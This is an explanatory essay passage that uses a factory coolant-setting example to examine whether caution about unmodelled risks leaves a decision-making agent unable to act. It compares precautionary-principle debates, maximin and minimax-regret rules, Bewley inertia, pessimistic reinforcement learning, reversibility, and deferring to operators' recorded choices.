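An agent that used the medical default of Λ = 1.5 for the coolant log would make the harmful choice, because the new setting would still appear certain to be better. Wear distorts the ratio of failure rates by a factor of 2.67, more than the largest of the 29 errors in RCT-DUPLICATE, even before matching. Drug researchers can compare patients with the same illness and adjust for over 100 characteristics, but the factory has no record of anything the operators considered. The size of the error depends on how people made the past choices and what they wrote down, so a default from one field is weak evidence for the right allowance in another.

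Gordon and colleagues' predictions became less accurate for cases unlike the training data, even within one company's advertising platform. They accounted for 87% of the variation for new campaigns by familiar advertisers, but 72% for advertisers absent from the training data. Using data from other industries to predict results for travel companies reduced the figure by 25 percentage points, and using one year's data to predict another's reduced it by 21. The researchers warn against assuming that their results hold on other platforms.

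The factory could build its own record by running coin-toss trials of several past changes and comparing the results with what the log had predicted. If it does this for 20 changes, and the next change is no different in kind, the chance that the next error will be larger than all the earlier ones is 1 in 21. As with a record of past surprises, this doesn't show how much larger the error might be. The record also covers only outcomes that the trials measured, so 20 accurate predictions about failures would not support any particular allowance for damage from coolant mist. For a wholly new kind of action, the agent has no earlier comparisons to count.

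## Does caution end in doing nothing?

An agent with no record to go by might make a very large allowance for missing variables. Critics argue that so much caution would leave it unable to act. A worst-case rule may reject every untried action, because any of them could be disastrous. An agent that ranks two actions only when it is sure which is better may be unable to rank any. A rule against unmodelled risks would also forbid doing nothing, because inaction has consequences that the model leaves out too.

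### The precautionary principle

The same dispute arises in environmental law over the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992 gives a weak version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, gives a strong one. It calls for precaution even when cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead.

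Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all". Regulating a technology and leaving it alone both create risks, so the principle forbids both. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and not others. They mind a loss more than a missed gain, assume that nature is benign, and overlook the side effects of the precaution itself. For example, an engineer who worries about mist from the new coolant may forget that nobody has checked the mist from the old one.

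Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, defends the principle but accepts that several common replies to the charge that it ends in doing nothing fail. One such reply requires a minimum standard of evidence before the principle applies, which doesn't help if the evidence that the precaution causes harm also meets that standard. Steel instead lets the standard of evidence, the kind of harm and the precaution vary from case to case. He requires that a version of the principle not recommend against the precaution it is meant to justify, and he prefers the cheaper of the precautions that meet this requirement. He also rejects decision rules under which scientific uncertainty can prevent action.

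Suppose the factory rejected a setting whenever a hidden variable consistent with the log could make it the worse choice. With no limit on hidden variables, this rule would exclude both settings, so it fails Steel's first test. A rule that requires some evidence of danger can pass. For example, an operator's report that the crew kept worn machines off the new setting counts against that setting and not the old one. But an agent that has never conceived of wear has no such evidence, so the rule would allow either setting.

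Steel also appeals to history. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, his *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* cites many cases in which too little precaution did severe harm and relatively few in which too much blocked or delayed a useful technology. This is some evidence that regulators have been too rash more often than too cautious. But cases of excessive caution may be undercounted, because a technology that was never developed leaves little evidence of what was lost. The reviewer's main complaint is that Steel's version of the precautionary principle could count the same harm two or three times: when scientists assess a technology, when a government chooses a decision rule, and when regulators apply that rule.

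### Decision rules on the coolant bounds

Whether a cautious rule leads the agent to do nothing depends on the rule and on the range of possibilities it covers. We can use the coolant bounds to compare maximin, the baseline rule (with the old setting as the baseline) and minimax regret, which picks the setting with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the better one.

At Λ = 6, the failure rate is between 5% and 40% with the new setting and between about 13.3% and 46.7% with the old one. The new setting's failure rate could therefore be up to 26.7 points higher than the old one's, or up to 41.7 points lower. The maximum regret is 26.7 points for choosing the new setting and 41.7 points for choosing the old one, so the new setting is the minimax-regret choice.

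The factory could also split its machines between the settings at random. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, give the split with the smallest maximum regret, a result they credit to the economist Charles Manski:

share on the new setting = largest possible benefit / (largest possible benefit + largest possible harm)

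Here that is 41.7 / (41.7 + 26.7), or 61%. The factory's regret can then be at most 16.3 points, whichever setting is better. Other values of Λ give these choices:

| Λ | Maximin | Minimax regret, one setting only | Minimax regret, split allowed | Baseline rule (old setting in use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | New | New | 100% new | New |
| 3 | New | New | 80% new | Old |
| 6 | New | New | 61% new | Old |
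| 8 | Old | New | 53% new | Old |
| No limit | Old | Old | 48% new | Old |

All the rules choose the new setting while Λ is below 2. The baseline rule changes its answer at 2, maximin at about 7.3, and minimax regret at about 8.8. The baseline rule does best here, but only because the factory started with the old setting. Two engineers who agree on every fact in the log can therefore reach opposite decisions because they chose different rules or different values of Λ.

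Maximin does not always favour the status quo, as its choice at Λ = 6 shows. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policymaker who must choose a decision rule before seeing any data. They prove that if the status quo's worst result could occur in circumstances where the new policy would be no better, no rule has a better worst case than always keeping the status quo. A policymaker who follows maximin may then as well ignore the data.

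The coolant example meets a similar condition when Λ has no limit, because the old setting could fail in 52% of runs while the new one failed in 64%. It doesn't meet the condition at Λ = 6, because if the old setting failed in 46.7% of runs, the new one could fail in at most 40%. Montiel Olea and colleagues add that if both options could be arbitrarily bad, every rule typically has the same worst case, so maximin gives no guidance.

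### Minimax regret can be bold

The objection that caution ends in doing nothing applies less to minimax regret. In *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification*, Qiu and Stoye (2026) consider an estimated effect with a standard error of σ and a hidden bias of up to k in either direction. If k is no more than about 1.25 × σ, the rule with the smallest maximum regret follows the estimate and ignores the possible bias. For a larger k, one such rule splits the population only when the estimate is near zero.

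In the coolant log, the new setting's advantage is 10 points with a standard error of 2.2, so a possible bias of up to 2.8 points would not change the rule's decision. If the advantage were only 2 points, with the same standard error, the rule would still put every machine on the new setting as long as the bias could not exceed about 3.2 points, even though the new setting could then be slightly harmful. With the logged 10-point advantage, if the engineers allowed for a bias of 15 points, which is the actual bias from wear, the rule would put 83% of machines on the new setting.

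Qiu and Stoye ask whether Colombia's government should raise the ability cut-off for a student subsidy that also has a cut-off for family wealth. They estimate that each affected student would lose about $6,300 in net benefits. Because the data describe only students at the present cut-off, Qiu and Stoye must assume a limit on how fast the subsidy's effect changes with ability. They tried nine combinations of this limit and the size of the increase. The rule keeps the present cut-off in five of them and raises it with a probability of between 6% and 24% in the other four.

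A cautious rule can also recommend substantial action. In *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (2022), DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad combined six climate models with seven discount rates, which set how much future costs count today. They found the best path of emissions cuts for each of the 42 combinations and added a 43rd policy of making no cuts. For most of the cost and damage values they tried, the policy with the smallest maximum regret kept warming below 2°C.

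This shows that caution need not mean inaction, since doing nothing was one of the policies compared and another policy did better. However, DeCanio and colleagues compared the policies only under models in which emissions do damage. Adding a model in which cutting emissions was itself dangerous could have changed the result, just as the job-difficulty model does in the factory example.

### When no action ranks above another

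Some theorists would rather leave two actions unranked than choose between them by comparing their worst cases. The economist Truman Bewley proposed this in 1986. *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains that his decision-maker considers several probability distributions and prefers one option to another only if it is better under all of them. To settle the remaining cases, Bewley assumed inertia, meaning that the decision-maker keeps the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution.

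In the coolant example, the new setting is again better only if the wear model's probability is below 2/3. If the engineers consider every probability from 30% to 60% plausible, the new setting is better under all of them, so the factory adopts it under Bewley's rule. If the range extends to 70%, the new setting is worse for probabilities above 2/3, so the factory keeps the old one.

Inertia prevents a series of switches that leaves the agent worse off than when it started. Suppose the factory can't rank its old setting against the new one, so it feels free to switch. Later a supplier offers the old coolant again at a slightly higher price. The factory can't rank that offer against the new setting either, and switches back. It now pays more for what it had at the start. Under Bewley's rule, it would have refused the first switch.

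The rule gives no reason to think that the status quo is good. It also requires a status quo, which may be hard to identify. If the old coolant goes out of production, the factory has to choose a replacement, and the rule doesn't help it decide which one.

Weaker standards don't help much. Statisticians usually reject a decision rule if another rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, no rule fails this test when the data can't show whether a policy helps or harms. Even a rule that adopted the policy only when the evidence looked bad would pass.

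### Tests of pessimism in reinforcement learning

Experiments in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, show that too much caution can be harmful. In 2003 Chris Gaskett examined agents that maximise their worst possible total reward, an approach that García and Fernández (2015) class as a worst-case method in their survey of safe reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter report that he found such extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

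The coolant example suggests why this goes wrong. Any single run can fail on either setting, so the worst outcome of 1,000 runs is 1,000 failures with either setting. An agent that considered only the worst outcome would have no reason to prefer a setting that fails in 1% of runs to one that fails in 99%. Gaskett proposed a milder version, in which the agent assumes that at each future step it has some probability of taking the worst action instead of the best.

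A less extreme rule can turn into this one if its uncertainty set is too large. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) studies agents that plan for the worst model whose relative entropy from a reference model is within a given limit. If p is the smallest positive probability in the reference model, then once the limit reaches ln(1/p), the worst model gives the worst next state probability 1. In the naive model, the smallest probability is the new setting's 10% failure rate, so this happens at a limit of 2.3. At or above that limit, the agent expects every run to fail on either setting and can't choose between them. A limit of 0.044, about 50 times smaller, would have been enough to include the new setting's true failure rate.

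Agents that learn only from a log use a different form of pessimism. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, they subtract a penalty from the estimated value of each action, and the penalty is larger where the data are thin:

cautious value = estimated reward + estimated future value − penalty for uncertainty

The agent therefore avoids poorly recorded actions even if their true value is high. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the classic version, which assigns the lowest possible reward to anything outside the data. Such an agent would reject every coolant the factory had never tried, including one that would have prevented all failures.

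This penalty also does little to protect against a missing variable. The standard error of the failure rate is about 1.5 percentage points on the new setting and 1.6 on the old. Adding two standard errors to each rate gives 13% and 23%, so the agent still chooses the new setting, even though that setting does the damage. It does reject the untried coolant, which might be harmless.

Later tests give mixed results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compared methods on data from a policy that was already good. Pessimism prevented a collapse, with two pessimistic methods scoring about 92% and a method without pessimism scoring 24.7%. But imitating the policy in the data did better still, at 96.8%.

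*UBP2* (2026) tested caution on four simulated robot tasks by penalising plans whose results were uncertain. The penalty applied only after training, when the agent was using what it had learned:

| Task | Success without the penalty | Success with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.2% | 51.0% |
| Second | 89.5% | 85.9% |
| Third | 36.4% | 6.4% |
| Fourth | 77.7% | 30.8% |

The scores with the penalty are noisy, with standard errors of 20 points or more on three tasks, but the losses on the first, third and fourth tasks are large. The paper suggests that the agent was uncertain where it had something to learn, and that this uncertainty predicted danger poorly.

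Caution reduced performance much less in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), where the agent started with a safe policy. An agent with such a policy to return to can be pessimistic about everything else and still perform well. In a simulated task of swinging up and balancing a pole, a more pessimistic agent consistently stayed within the safety limits without losing much performance, though less pessimistic agents did somewhat better. On a real race car, the method improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit as it learned.

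### DiGiovanni's argument about large-scale choices

The factory's engineers at least know what they are trying to reduce. Anthony DiGiovanni's argument concerns people who want to do the most good for everyone affected, however distant in space or time. To compare two actions by that standard, they would need to weigh each one's consequences over the whole future. They can describe most of these consequences only vaguely and haven't thought of others at all.

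The first action is better on some reasonable ways of filling the gaps, and the second is better on others. DiGiovanni thinks any choice between these ways would be arbitrary, so the person has no justification for calling either action better. He doesn't claim that the unknown effects are bad, which would favor caution, or that they cancel out. The same applies to doing nothing, so on his view Bewley's inertia would have no justification here either. The person loses guidance from this one goal, but other moral reasons, such as a duty not to harm the people nearby, still apply.

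DiGiovanni takes past discoveries that reversed the case for an action as evidence that other such reversals remain undiscovered. For example, someone who campaigns against eating beef may learn that people switch partly to smaller animals, which spend more days on factory farms for each calorie they provide. The campaign could then increase the suffering it was meant to reduce.

He exempts local goals in familiar settings, such as treating a headache or choosing a present for a friend. Success at these depends on a few things the person can picture and judge, so unknown distant consequences don't matter to the goal. Reducing failures over the next 1,000 runs is also a local goal, yet a variable nobody had thought of still reverses the right answer. The factory is better off than the altruist mainly because it can count the failures and change its decision within weeks, while the altruist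 will never learn how the whole future turned out.

Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, replies that this kind of unawareness is often just unfinished thinking. The campaigner may already have known that people switch to smaller animals and that these animals spend more days on farms per calorie, and only needed to put the facts together. West models such a person as making a series of estimates of how much better one action is than another. If she could predict which way more thought would move her estimate, she should move it now, so the expected change is always zero. Let v be her present estimate and R the total squared change she still expects. Then:

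probability that further thought reverses the ranking ≤ 1 / (1 + v² / R)

The probability is at most 20% if v is twice the square root of R, and at most 10% if v is three times the square root of R. West argues that people tend to think first of the considerations they judge most important, so R shrinks and they can eventually stop. Similarly, the chess program Stockfish searches for longer when its choice of best move keeps changing, and plays once the choice has settled.

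The formula is sound, but the agent has to estimate R. The coolant agent estimates that the new setting is better by 10 points. For the probability of a reversal to be 10%, the square root of R would have to be 3.3 points or less, but learning the full facts about wear would move the estimate by 15 points. Pedro Afonso, commenting on West's essay, made the related objection that chess programs evaluate positions well because they have processed many similar ones, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West agreed that some scepticism about estimates of R is reasonable.

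West's reply works for an engineer who knows about tool wear but hasn't yet connected it with the log, not for an agent whose only information is two columns of data, because thinking can't supply the missing third column. He acknowledges that the bound may not be small and that a person's best guess may still be bad. In his experience, the most convincing reversals of judgement came from new facts, not further thought. If that is right, DiGiovanni's problem mostly remains, as a problem of missing facts, and the dispute is about whether a person with so few facts should still use precise probabilities.

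### The value of being able to go back

Much of the paralysis disappears if the agent can undo its choice. Over 1,000 runs, a permanent switch to the new setting prevents 100 failures under the naive model and adds 50 under the wear model, which is why the Bayesian factory would switch only if the wear model's probability, p, was below 2/3.

Now suppose it can change back after 100 runs, and that those runs are enough to show which model is right. The change could still prevent 100 failures, but it could cause only 5. The new setting is then worth trying if p is below 95%, so an engineer who thinks the change is probably a mistake can still agree to try it.

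If the change is permanent, the same reasoning favours waiting. Suppose a neighbouring factory's trial will show which model is right by the time this factory has finished another 100 runs. Keeping the old setting for those runs leads to 10 more failures than the new one if the naive model is correct, and prevents 50 if the wear model is correct. The factory should therefore wait if p is above 1 in 6, although it would adopt the new setting at that probability if it expected no trial result. It would be waiting for a specific result, and for at most 100 runs, unlike the inaction that critics of caution have in mind.

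These figures apply only if the factory can undo the damage as well as the decision, which it can't do with corrosion or a wrecked machine. Trying the new setting on a few machines first limits such losses, provided the harm doesn't spread. Delay can also cause irreversible harm. While a government waits for better climate models, for example, carbon dioxide continues to build up in the atmosphere.

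### Splitting the machines to learn which setting is better

In an earlier analysis, Manski shows that a minimax-regret planner who doesn't know which treatment is better divides the population between the treatments, whereas a Bayesian planner who maximises expected welfare will normally give everyone the same treatment if welfare rises in proportion to the results. The split is a hedge, and if it is random, it is also an experiment.

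*Adaptive Minimax-Regret Treatment Choice with Application to Drug Approval* builds on this with a rule under which the planner divides each new group of people according to what is known at the time, then adjusts the division as results arrive. The paper suggests that a regulator could permit partial marketing of a new drug while evidence accumulates, instead of choosing between approval and refusal.

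In the factory at Λ = 6, the first group would have 61% of its machines, chosen at random, on the new setting. About 18% of runs would fail, compared with 16% under the operators. After about 940 runs, the expected difference between the settings would be two standard errors, and the factory could start moving machines to the old one. By then the split would have caused about 19 more failures than the operators would have. The old setting saves only 1 failure per 100 runs compared with the operators, so the factory would need another 1,900 runs to make up for those failures. The split is worthwhile if the machines will run for years, but not if the factory is about to replace them.

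A split also has drawbacks. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that policymakers may be unwilling to treat similar people differently, and that infinitely many rules can tie for the smallest maximum regret yet recommend different splits from the same data. They also assume that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else. Coolant mist breaks this assumption because it could reach every worker even if the factory used the new coolant on only every second machine.

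### Falling back on a known record

The comparison of decision rules left out the option of letting the operators keep choosing, which has a failure rate of 16% at every Λ. With this option included, maximin chooses the new setting when Λ is below 2 and leaves the operators in charge when Λ is above 2. Minimax regret, if it must choose a single option, leaves them in charge when Λ is above about 3.4. With no limit on Λ, the largest possible regret from leaving the operators in charge is 12 points, compared with 48 for the old setting and 52 for the new one.

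Both rules now come within one point of the best failure rate, and neither needs an accurate value of Λ. But the agent has to let the operators decide, not just copy how often they use the new setting. If it used the new setting on a random 40% of runs, to match the log, 17% of runs would fail, because the agent can't hear which machines are worn.

This default doesn't rule out unrecorded harm such as corrosion, and the 16% could change if the experienced operators retired. A newly built factory has no record from operators, so it would have to start with a small trial.
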